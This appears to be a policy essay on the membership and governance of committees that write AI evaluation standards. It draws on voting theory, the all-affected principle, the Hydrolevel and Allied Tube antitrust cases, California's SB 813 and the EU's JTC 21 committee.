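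The model fits AI evaluation less well than it fits a choice between two wireless protocols. It includes only the benefits to the participating firms, and it assumes that both prefer a better standard, apart from wanting their own to win. But a developer may lose from a better test if its AI system would fail that test. Its patience is then no evidence that its proposal is good. Farrell and Simcoe also note that smaller firms are often keener to have a standard soon, so waiting may favour large firms' proposals for reasons unrelated to quality.

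### Rules, adoption and the missing measure of quality

A company that sponsors a technology can sometimes take its proposal to another committee if it dislikes the first. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examined nearly 60 standard-setting bodies, using websites, records, surveys and interviews. Bodies that were friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions from them, such as licensing a patent free of charge. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where sponsors had more choice.

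In their explanation, users adopt a standard only if they expect to benefit. The owner of an obviously attractive technology can therefore choose a sympathetic standards body and make few concessions, while the owner of a doubtful one needs approval from a more demanding body to persuade users. Users' ability to reject a standard may be a weak check on evaluation standards, because a model that passed a lenient test can harm people who never chose to use it. For example, an attacker could use the model against a hospital.

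Chiao and colleagues also report that friendliness to sponsors is associated with higher quality. They used the maturity of the technical field as a proxy for quality, reasoning that standards in mature fields are more attractive, and did not test the standards themselves. Their finding is therefore little evidence that committees full of developers would write good tests.

There is also some evidence on adoption. Simcoe cites his earlier work with Marc Rysman, which found that a patent receives more citations from other patents after its owner discloses it to a standard-setting body. He takes this as indirect evidence that endorsement matters. Earlier drafts of his IETF study also found that standards that took longer received more citations. The extra argument may have improved them, but he acknowledges that important standards would attract more argument and more citations anyway. He also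 notes that technical quality can be difficult to measure.

The studies cover delay, licensing rules and signs of adoption, but leave open whether a different committee would have written a better standard. The gap is wider for AI evaluation, where the most important part of quality is validity, or whether a test measures what it should. Engineers notice a bad compatibility standard because devices fail to connect, but a bad evaluation standard lets a dangerous model pass, and people may find out only when someone misuses it. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observe in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that when performance is hard to measure, people become more sceptical of interested participants' claims about their favoured design. Users of an AI evaluation standard would have good reason to share that scepticism.

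A committee could check directly whether its draft standard is valid, at some expense. It could ask several laboratories to use the draft to test models whose abilities the organisers already know, then count how many dangerous models pass. The result would be informative regardless of who wrote the draft, but it would not show how the next model will behave. Someone would still have to choose the known models fairly.

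### Developers and evaluators on the same committee

Developers usually know most about how their own models behave under test, including which tools and prompts bring out an ability, how often the safeguards fail, and how much results vary between runs. They also gain most from a lenient threshold, since a failed test can delay a product. Excluding them would remove much of the relevant knowledge, but if they controlled the committee, they would set the pass mark for their own models.

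Outside evaluators have tested several companies' models and are less likely to share one developer's blind spots. Because they sell testing, they have an interest in requiring more attempts per network, while developers have an interest in requiring fewer, and this opposition can be useful. If two of seven members always vote for fewer attempts and two always vote for more, those votes cancel out and the other three decide. If each of the three is right 70% of the time, the committee chooses correctly 78% of the time. That is worse than seven impartial members would do, but far better than the 53% the committee achieves when nobody offsets the two developers' votes.

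Developers and evaluators won't disagree about everything. A large developer and an established evaluator might both favour an elaborate test that small firms can't afford. Developers don't always agree with each other either. One with strong safeguards may want a strict test that its rivals will fail. Counting developers and evaluators therefore isn't enough to predict how a committee will vote, because the balance of interests can change from one clause to the next.

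### When a small group is better, and when a broad one is

The case for a small expert group is strong when the question is factual and only a few people can answer it well. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time can outperform 21 people who are each right 60% of the time, but the experts can lose this advantage if they think alike.

| Committee | Chance of a correct majority if members judge independently | Chance if a majority always votes alike |
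|---|---|---|
| 3 experts, each right 80% of the time | 90% | 80% |
| 21 members, each right 60% of the time | 83% | 60% |

The committee of three independent experts does best of the four. The committee of 21 independent members does slightly better than three experts who come from the same company and share its assumptions. The large committee in which most members follow a single lead does worst, because it has neither the experts' knowledge nor the benefit of many separate judgements. Adding members therefore helps only if they are better than chance on the question and make their own judgements. A new member who relies entirely on a developer's briefing adds a vote but very little independent judgement.

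Small groups can also be quick, which is partly why CEN and CENELEC turned to one for drafting. Chiao and colleagues describe small, invitation-only groups that reach agreement rapidly, but note that many people place more trust in approval from slower, more open bodies. A small group is a safer choice when outsiders can test its draft, because they can catch a mistake its members share before it becomes the standard.

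Broad committees have the advantage when the relevant knowledge is spread across different organizations. A security researcher may know how models attack a network, while a hospital's technical staff know that half of its machines run old software that they are afraid to update. If the simulated networks all have current software, the experts could measure break-ins accurately and still miss how vulnerable the hospital is. But the hospital can contribute this knowledge only if it can spare someone who can follow the drafting, and the experts have to listen to that person.

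The jury theorem's main assumption, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, is that one alternative is objectively correct, so the theorem doesn't help with questions that have no such answer. It can apply to the question of whether ten attempts find weaknesses that one attempt misses. But whether a model that breaks into three networks out of 20 is safe enough to sell depends partly on how much risk people should have to accept for the sake of a useful product. Experts can estimate the damage, but their expertise gives them no special authority to accept it on behalf of a hospital's patients. For that decision, the case for a broad committee rests mainly on legitimacy.

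A standard-setting body could divide the work, with a small group of experts advising on the number of attempts and the tools used in testing, and a broader group setting the threshold. The division would be imperfect because a threshold's strictness depends on how many attempts testers make, so the broader group would need to understand the experts' choices well enough to challenge them.

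## When few firms hold seats and many are affected

The claim that a hospital's patients should help decide how much hacking risk they bear rests on what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence decisions that affect them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He was writing about elections, but most contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024) also apply the idea to companies, charities and voluntary associations.

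Applied to an evaluation standard, the argument has five premises:

1. The standard imposes costs or risks on people who did not write it.
2. Those people should have a say in it.
3. The members of the committee cannot speak for them.
4. A chance to comment on the draft is not enough of a say.
5. Knowing more about testing does not entitle anyone to decide for everybody else.

If all five premises are true, the committee should seat the people affected or representatives they have chosen. The first is hard to dispute once a law or contract relies on the standard, but the other four are less certain.

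### Who counts as affected

In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates his version of the principle, which is that a decision should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome on any possible agenda. The network-intrusion test shows why the principle has to be this broad. Requiring one attempt per network would cost a small developer little, but requiring ten may force it to close. A rule that seated only those affected by the final decision would be useless, because nobody could apply it until the committee had decided.

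Counting every possible outcome solves that problem but includes almost everyone. Goodin accepts this, and thinks everyone in the world would ideally vote on everything. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference. That may be roughly right for an electorate of millions, but not for a committee. If seven affected members split four to three, and 14 unaffected members vote at random, the random votes reverse the result about 40% of the time.

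A critical paper, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of deciding who belongs in which decision-making group. A narrower rule, the "all-subjected" principle, would include only those who must obey the decision. In his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin argues that this rule too would extend voting rights well beyond a country's borders. For an evaluation standard, it would include the developers who have to run the test but leave out the patients whose hospital a model might attack.

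*Defining the demos* argues instead that any group may run its own affairs provided it doesn't injure others, so what the group may do matters more than who belongs to it. On this view, two developers could agree on a private testing format without consulting anybody, but a legislature would need a better reason to impose that format on the rest of the industry.

Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that suits standards committees better. They treat it as a reason to investigate when a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. The principle can then help identify a gap, such as a committee on hospital intrusions with no hospital on it, though it can't determine how to allocate 21 seats.

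Fung and Gray also think it is more natural to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them than to give everyone an equal share. But people can measure that effect in different ways, as the cost of testing shows.

### A $2 million test

A hypothetical standard requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $2 million a year on testing. Both developers in the table have a 10% profit margin before the new cost.

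| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Testing cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 10% |
| Cost as a share of profit | 0.2% | 100% |

The standard costs both firms the same amount in dollars, but as a share of revenue it costs the small firm 500 times as much and takes all its profit.

The large firm may even welcome this. If ten such small firms close, and the large one picks up a quarter of their $200 million in sales, it earns an extra $5 million at the same margin, which more than pays for its own testing. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. The large firm may also have better motives, such as a belief that the test is necessary or a fear that a careless competitor's accident would damage the whole industry. Or it may already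 run the test, in which case the standard costs it almost nothing extra. All these reasons lead to the same vote, so the vote is poor evidence of any one of them.

Exempting small firms would remove the burden but might also exempt a dangerous model, because a model's ability to hack into a hospital doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A shared testing laboratory or a subsidy would avoid that problem but would need funding.

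### Speaking for people outside the room

Whether a large developer can speak for its smaller competitors depends on the clause. Goodin's discussion of guardians, who represent people unable to act for themselves, offers two tests. A guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them when her own differ.

A large developer may know roughly what a small one would pay for testing. If both want a clear reporting format, the large firm can serve the small one by arguing for itself. But their interests conflict on the $2 million requirement, and the large firm has no reason to put its competitor's interests first. An association of small firms is more likely to put those interests first, and its members can replace a delegate who argues badly. A consumer group may be just as willing to put patients' interests first but know much less about AI models.

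Goodin doubts that personal guardians can protect people in the distant future, since knowledge and concern fade with distance. He prefers to impose duties through public policy. A standard-setting body could do something similar by requiring each draft to include an estimate of what compliance would cost a firm with $20 million in revenue. The estimate would be useful even if no small firm attended, although the committee could still read it and leave the draft unchanged.

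The same limit applies to public comment. If a hospital comments that its machines run old software, a committee that wants a realistic test has a reason to listen. But if a small developer writes that the test would cost 10% of its revenue, the members may already know this and not mind. The fourth premise is therefore strongest where outsiders' interests conflict with the members', and weaker where outsiders mainly offer information.

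Expertise can justify a seat without any mandate from the people affected. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends the participation of members with a personal interest, as long as the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. But expertise justifies a say only on the questions it covers. An engineer who understands intrusion testing has good grounds for a place in the drafting group, but that knowledge gives them no right to decide what a small firm should pay or to accept a risk on a patient's behalf.

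### Why people with small stakes stay away

Many committees would admit a small firm or a patients' group that applied, but few apply. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. When everyone in a group benefits from an effort whether or not they contributed, each member weighs the full cost of contributing against only its own share of the gain. A large group can therefore fail to act even when action would benefit every member.

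Suppose, using invented figures, that following a three-year project costs $300,000 in staff time and travel. A cheaper test for small firms would be worth $1.5 million to each of 400 such firms, and sending one advocate would raise the chance of getting it by ten percentage points.

| Who might attend | Expected gain to one attender | Expected gain to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer with $100 million at stake in a clause | $10 million | $10 million |
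| One of 400 small firms | $150,000 | $60 million |
| One of 10 million patients, each with $5 at stake | 50 cents | $5 million |

Only the large developer attends, although the 400 small firms would together gain 200 times the cost of sending somebody. They could fund an advocate for $750 each, but each firm would do better still if the other 399 paid. Olson noted that associations often overcome this problem by offering benefits that only members receive, such as insurance or legal advice. Governments can also pay for representation, as the EU does for small firms, consumers and workers.

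Olson's account works less well for charities and academics, who often attend for reasons other than money. A small firm may also be right to stay away when a large firm wants the same clause, since it can save its $300,000 and let the large firm argue for it.

### When the standard binds only five firms

The balance changes if a standard applies only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If there are five of them, every firm that must follow the standard can have a seat on the committee, and each has enough at stake to use it.

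Most of the risk may fall on people without a seat on the committee. If a committee of five developers requires a test that costs each of them $2 million a year, they pay $10 million in total. If the test also cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion attack on hospitals by one percentage point, it saves everyone else an expected $50 million a year. The developers would still save money by rejecting the test, unless courts or customers made them bear the losses from an attack.

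The small number of firms attending matters little for this standard. Hospitals, the insurers who pay for break-ins, and public authorities have a stronger claim to the remaining seats than a hundred small developers whom the standard doesn't cover. A committee of 15 could include all five frontier developers without exceeding ANSI's usual limit of one-third. Some smaller firms would still have a claim under Goodin's broad formula, either because a later edition might cover them or because they build products on frontier models and would suffer if testing delayed a release.

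An agreement among five competitors on how thoroughly to test their own products would also raise antitrust questions. The US Supreme Court ruled on the misuse of standards committees twice in the 1980s, in disputes about boilers and electrical wiring.

### Hydrolevel: a letter from the committee

The first case concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members. Forty-six states had adopted its boiler code. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, since a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

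*American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (US Supreme Court, 1982) describes what happened next. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they normally did with such questions, so he answered a letter he had helped to write. He avoided showing his reply to the full subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy and sent it on the society's stationery.

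The reply implied that a time delay was unsafe. The appeals court pointed out that this didn't follow, because a device placed high enough could wait a little and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but also confirmed the intent of the earlier letter and added a warning that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. An internal ASME investigation cleared everyone. James's part in the original letter became public only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

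Hydrolevel sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's company for $75,000. ASME, the remaining defendant, went to trial, and the jury found against it. The trial court entered judgment for more than $7 million, but the appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation.

In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. It held that a standards organisation is liable when people acting with its apparent authority break antitrust law, even if they do so only to benefit their employers. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. The dissenters objected that ASME had gained nothing. They added that it received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone and might protect itself by refusing to answer them.

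A 1973 memo, entered as an exhibit, suggests that James's employer knew his seat was valuable. In it, an executive recommended keeping James, praised his skill in getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" in the company's favour, and called this "a planned strategy". Balanced voting would not have stopped the original letter, because nobody voted on it. An AI committee would be open to the same abuse if a developer's employee could decide alone whether a competitor's testing method complied with the standard.

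### Allied Tube: 394 votes to 390

A vote did decide the second case, which concerned the National Electrical Code. The fire-protection association NFPA publishes the code, and 25 states had adopted it word for word. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. A company called Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit, which it said was easier to bend and cheaper to install. However, there was a scientific basis for concern that plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of NFPA's expert panels approved the proposal, which then went to the wider membership at the 1980 annual meeting.

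According to *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (US Supreme Court, 1988), the steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the largest steel-conduit maker, recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The producers spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses, roughly $435 a voter. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal. It lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of them had not voted.

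The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel producers had got round the rules without breaking them. A jury agreed that they had broken no rules and accepted that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe, but still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled to $11.4 million.

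Allied's defence relied on *Noerr*, a 1961 decision that protects companies from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby the government. Allied argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying because states routinely turned the code into law. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that a company with an economic interest loses *Noerr*'s protection, at least when it takes part in the actual decision of a private association of market participants. It also held that the association's rules could not excuse Allied's conduct if they lacked safeguards against bias.

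Justice White, dissenting, argued that legislatures rely on these associations because the people who design, make and sell a product understand it best. He feared that such people would stop speaking frankly if they risked a lawsuit whenever they opposed a competitor's product. The majority replied that Allied could still present accurate scientific evidence and argue for it vigorously. Under that reasoning, an AI developer may explain why a competitor's safeguards fail, but it risks liability if it recruits voters to exclude those safeguards from a standard.

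### The limits of antitrust law

The two decisions gave standards organisations a strong reason to supervise the people who act in their name. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing the technical questions it received and its answers, so that outsiders could spot bad answers. In 2004, Congress limited the organisations' liability to actual rather than triple damages if they notify the authorities of their standards work, but this protection does not cover the companies on their committees.

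A lawsuit is a slow way to correct a standard. Before its trial began, Hydrolevel had sold everything for salvage value except its legal claim. The electrical code had allowed plastic conduit in all buildings by 1987, the year before the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube*. The damages in that case also covered only the harm that the code itself caused in the market, and excluded losses from governments adopting it.

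A small developer facing the $2 million test would have a weaker case than either company, because the test could have been adopted without anyone planting a letter or packing a meeting. Most courts weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a genuine safety test has obvious benefits. Antitrust law also doesn't require anyone to pay for the small firm to attend meetings.

Antitrust law offers patients even less. If five developers settle on a lenient test, they might not exclude any competitor, and the patients have no lost sales to claim for. An agreement to hold back safer products might be illegal, but voting for a low pass mark after open debate probably isn't. Lobbying also remains protected after *Allied Tube*, so the same developers could jointly press a legislature to adopt their preferred test without breaking antitrust law.

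## California's seven-seat commission and why it was dropped

California nearly gave some of these interests fixed seats on a public standard-setting body. In June 2026, a state bill, SB 813, proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September did not include the commission.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses of them. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. A month later he replaced the entire text with a scheme for certifying AI, which he then redesigned three times.

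| Version | Who would choose the standards or methods | Who would oversee the work | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifying organisations | Attorney General | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| January 2026 | Private verification organisations | Eight-member commission | None |
| June 2026 | Seven-member commission | The same commission | None at first; from July, an audit is relevant but not conclusive |
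| Signed law, September 2026 | Evaluators propose methods, and a state agency identifies existing standards | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### Private certifiers

In the March 2025 version, California's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant had to submit a plan for judging whether a model's risks were acceptable, which the Attorney General could reject but not edit. Designated organizations would certify models, and certification would protect a developer in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

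Fathom, which sponsored the bill, argues that specialist certifiers can keep updating their standards as the technology develops. Analysts for the Senate Judiciary Committee thought the certifiers would lower those standards to attract customers, since clients of a lenient certifier would still gain legal protection.

Two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, complained instead that the scheme left industry out. TechNet wanted California to work through established bodies such as ISO and ANSI. A coalition of consumer and children's groups opposed handing a regulator's job to private organisations at all, and doubted that anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the bill's requirements. In May McNerney weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome. The Senate Appropriations Committee then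 held the bill for the rest of the year.

### A commission without industry, then with it

McNerney's January 2026 version dropped the legal protection and had a state commission designate the private organisations, now called independent verification organisations. Its eight members would include the Attorney General, the state's emergency services director and six people chosen by the Governor, one of them for a "comprehensive understanding" of frontier models. No member could work for a company that developed or deployed AI, or own shares in an AI developer except through a fund. Members would have to wait a year after leaving before taking a job with a verification organisation.

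Those rules would have kept developers' employees off the commission, but they would also have limited the Governor's choice for the frontier seat to academics, government testers and former employees who had sold their shares.

The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. In June, while the bill was in the Assembly, McNerney reversed the approach and gave AI businesses two seats. His office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* presented the new commission as a counterpart to the bodies behind electrical standards and the LEED scheme for green buildings. The commission would write two tiers of voluntary standards. Minimum compliance standards would help an auditor judge whether an AI system met state law, and advanced safety standards would identify systems that went well beyond it.

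| Seat | Who filled it in the June text | Change in July |
|---|---|---|
| A business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | None |
| A business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | None |
| An academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | None |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly appoints |
| Workers' legal and economic interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee appoints |
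| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor appoints a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance |
| Attorney General, or a designee | Held by virtue of office | None |

Business had two of the seven seats, or 29%, which is within ANSI's usual one-third limit for safety standards. But every company that develops or deploys AI had to share those two seats. A bank with a customer-service chatbot deploys AI, as does a hospital that uses software to read scans. The Governor could have given the larger firms' seat to OpenAI, a supermarket chain or a hospital. If the commission had taken up the network-intrusion test, that appointment might have decided whether it had a member who knew how models behave under test or one familiar with the age of the hospital's machines.

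The June text opened the commission to AI companies but didn't guarantee a seat to a frontier developer. It dropped January's requirement for a member who understood frontier models, along with the limit of two full terms and the rules on shares, outside employment and later jobs. That left the bill with no conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners, though California's general conflict-of-interest laws might still have applied.

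Third-party evaluators had no seat of their own either, although a university tester might have taken the academic seat, and a non-profit evaluator might have represented civil society. Accountants did have a seat. They know a lot about auditors' independence and how much evidence an auditor needs before signing a report, which would help in setting rules for AI auditors, but they are less likely to know how many attempts an intrusion test requires. Accounting firms might also sell AI audits, which would give them the same commercial interest as evaluators in requiring more audits.

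Read literally, the text excluded a business with exactly 100 workers from both business seats. Changing "more than 100" to "100 or more" would have fixed this drafting slip. Using headcount at all was a larger problem, because a start-up with 60 employees might train a dangerous model while a retailer with 5,000 might only buy a harmless one. The text also didn't mention ownership, so an 80-person subsidiary of a large developer could apparently have taken the small firm's seat.

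The commission might never have met even if it had been kept. If another bill, AB 1709, became law and created an "e-Safety Advisory Commission", that body would have taken over the work and the seven seats would have lapsed.

### Can seven people cover AI?

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, sets out the arguments over the commission's design. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for every field that uses AI, including healthcare, finance, transport and cybersecurity. It said that established standard-setting bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

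This objection is stronger against a commission that drafts standards than against one that approves them. SB 813 required the commission to consult outsiders, convene working groups and start from existing standards. Seven generalists could therefore have judged drafts by specialists, much as a hospital's board approves a surgical policy that none of its members could have written. But they would still have needed to recognize when a draft was wrong, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives no reason to expect a majority vote to help on questions where members do no better than chance.

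But the established bodies are slow, and large AI companies already take part in them. A public commission might have been quicker, and its two business members could not have outvoted the other five.

The Chamber also asked what legal status the standards would have. California agencies normally adopt regulations under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment and allows court challenges. SB 813 didn't specify whether the commission had to follow that procedure. The analyst for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested applying the Act to the standards. The analyst also suggested either giving the commission more staff or having working groups develop individual standards for its approval. The July amendments made none of these changes.

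They did respond to Encode, an AI policy group, which wanted the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the members so that no branch of government had undue influence. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee each gained one appointment. But another amendment replaced the accountancy board's president with an accountant chosen by the Governor. The Governor's appointments therefore fell from five to four, which was still a majority of seven. (The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis counts five after the change, but the text lists four.)

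If the commission had decided by simple majority, the two business members, the academic and the accountant could have adopted a standard against the votes of civil society, workers and the Attorney General. The four might not have agreed, since an AI safety researcher may be a tough critic of developers, but the Governor would have chosen all four. The bill didn't set a voting rule that might have required wider support.

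Supporters wanted a standing body because technical requirements written into a statute can be out of date before they take effect. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a commission could keep revising its standards while independent auditors applied them. The group also liked the two tiers, which would let developers credibly show that they had exceeded the minimum.

The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, also supported the bill and pointed to its own 2024 recommendation for a central AI council. That council was to oversee the state government's use of AI, which would require different knowledge from setting tests for private companies' models, so the recommendation gives this design only limited support.

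### August 2026

According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on 13 August, with the commission still in the text. On 24 August McNerney amended the bill again, removing the commission and the two tiers of standards. After further changes on 26 August, the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the new version the same day with no votes against.

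The legislative record collected by CalMatters gives no reason for the removal. The final Senate analysis says only that the Assembly's amendments "recast the responsibilities" of the state agency and the verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, doesn't mention the commission.

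Cost is a plausible explanation for dropping the commission. The Appropriations Committee's analyst expected the plan to create ongoing costs of "tens of millions of dollars" for the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which would have housed the commission. Little of that would have gone to the seven members. The analyst expected the agency to hire AI experts to turn working groups' advice into standards, and staff to take those standards through rulemaking. The August amendments removed both the seats and the duty to write standards, which accounted for much of the work.

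The choice of the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which had only opened on 1 July, had also caused concern. The state's Department of Technology, which already advises the legislature on frontier AI definitions under a 2025 law, warned that a second body might give conflicting advice and consult the same people. The final version moved the work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the department. This made coordination easier, but the department's warning may not have been the reason for the change.

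Political opposition might also have played a part. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce were among the bill's opponents in July, but the Senate's final analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. The amendments may have satisfied the others. However, the analysis also listed only three supporters, far fewer than in July, so some groups on both sides may not have written again about the new text.

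### What the signed law requires

The law takes effect in January 2027. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide what evaluators have to submit when they apply to become independent verification organisations, what qualifies them, and when they can lose the status. It must also convene working groups, including "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts", to help identify standards and develop these criteria. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but the law sets no separate deadline for doing so.

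The text doesn't set a size for the groups, limit any interest category, or require the safety experts to be independent of the companies. Read literally, it would allow a group of 12 engineers and safety researchers from four rival developers. Rivalry would provide some protection, because one developer's engineers could point out that another's proposal suited its own model, but they would have less reason to object to a lenient test that suited all four.

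Workers, consumers and civil society lost their reserved seats and are now on a list of nine kinds of organisation and stakeholder that the agency must consult "as appropriate". Accountants had a reserved seat on 13 August and a place on the consultation list on 24 August, but the amendments of 26 August removed them from that list, except where they count as AI auditors.

The same late amendments relaxed the rule on evaluators' independence. The 24 August text had defined a verification organisation as one without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final law requires the agency to consider operational and management independence, and whether financial relationships affect the evaluator's judgement. The developer may pay the evaluator at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

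A strict ban on financial dependence might have disqualified many experienced evaluators. The final rule stops a developer from paying an evaluator $1 million for a pass and nothing for a fail. It doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different evaluator the next year, so an evaluator that relies on one large client may still hesitate to fail that client. The agency could address this in its detailed criteria, for example by limiting the share of income an evaluator may earn from one client.

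Verification organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. They must summarise their standards and methods and disclose changes in governance or funding that affect their independence. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Evaluators also propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. In testing for network intrusion, one might allow ten attempts per network with the safeguards off, while another might allow only one with them on. The agency could designate both unless its criteria ruled one out, and a developer could then hire whichever it preferred. This revives part of the Judiciary Committee's 2025 concern about certifiers competing for business, although a favourable result no longer gives the developer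 a ready-made defence in court.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the publication that California had taken a first step towards a system with more audits. She also thought safety audits work best against defined expectations. The June versions of the two bills would have created both the registry and a commission to define those expectations, but the commission had been dropped by September.

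### Fixed seats or open working groups

Open groups avoid some of the commission's problems. The agency could convene one group on hospitals and another on banking, which would address much of the Chamber's objection about expertise. It could invite all the frontier developers and several specialist evaluators, none of whom were guaranteed one of the seven seats. A firm with exactly 100 workers could also join.

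The commission would have made it easier to see who was responsible for a standard. Seven named people would have approved each one, and anyone could have seen if the workers' seat was vacant. California's open-meetings law generally covers commissions created by statute, so the public could probably have watched its meetings. The signed law doesn't require the working groups to meet in public, publish their membership or record disagreements.

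Working groups have less formal power than the commission would have had, because they only advise the agency. An unbalanced group does little damage if the agency has the staff to question its advice. An agency without that expertise may adopt what the group's engineers recommend, which makes the group's membership almost as important as the commission's would have been. The Governor also appoints the agency's secretary, so the final decision now rests with one appointee instead of seven members from several sources. Encode had asked for shared appointments in July but still supported the final bill.

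The new law doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence. The Business Software Alliance complained that the law doesn't define these identified standards and that voluntary audits could become expected in practice. A developer that never joined a working group might have to explain to a court why it skipped a test that its competitors' engineers had recommended.

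Under the law, the agency can still add safeguards by reserving places for workers and consumers, capping the number of developers' employees in each group and publishing everyone's funding.

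## Who sits on the European AI standards committee

CEN and CENELEC set up Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee doesn't publish its members' names or funding, and two attempts to count its experts differ on whether most come from industry. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a letter to a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, puts the number of registered experts at more than 200.

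JTC 21's work for the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission first asked for these standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and replaced that request in 2025 with one on the high-risk requirements. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate code of practice, so JTC 21 would not write the network-intrusion test for a frontier model under its current mandate. Another invented example, closer to JTC 21's work, is a test that compares how often recruitment software rejects equally qualified men and women, for which somebody has to decide how large a gap is allowed.

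That is an unusual question for a harmonised standard. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters like how easily a toy catches fire. A laboratory can measure both flammability and the gap in rejection rates, but measurement alone can't determine how much unfairness to allow.

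### The route through a national body

An expert normally joins a national body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, takes part in its mirror committee and asks for a place in one of JTC 21's working groups. She may have to pay a membership fee. Once in a working group, she can log in to an online platform that holds the minutes and a list of members. The list gives each person's contact details and national body, but not their employer.

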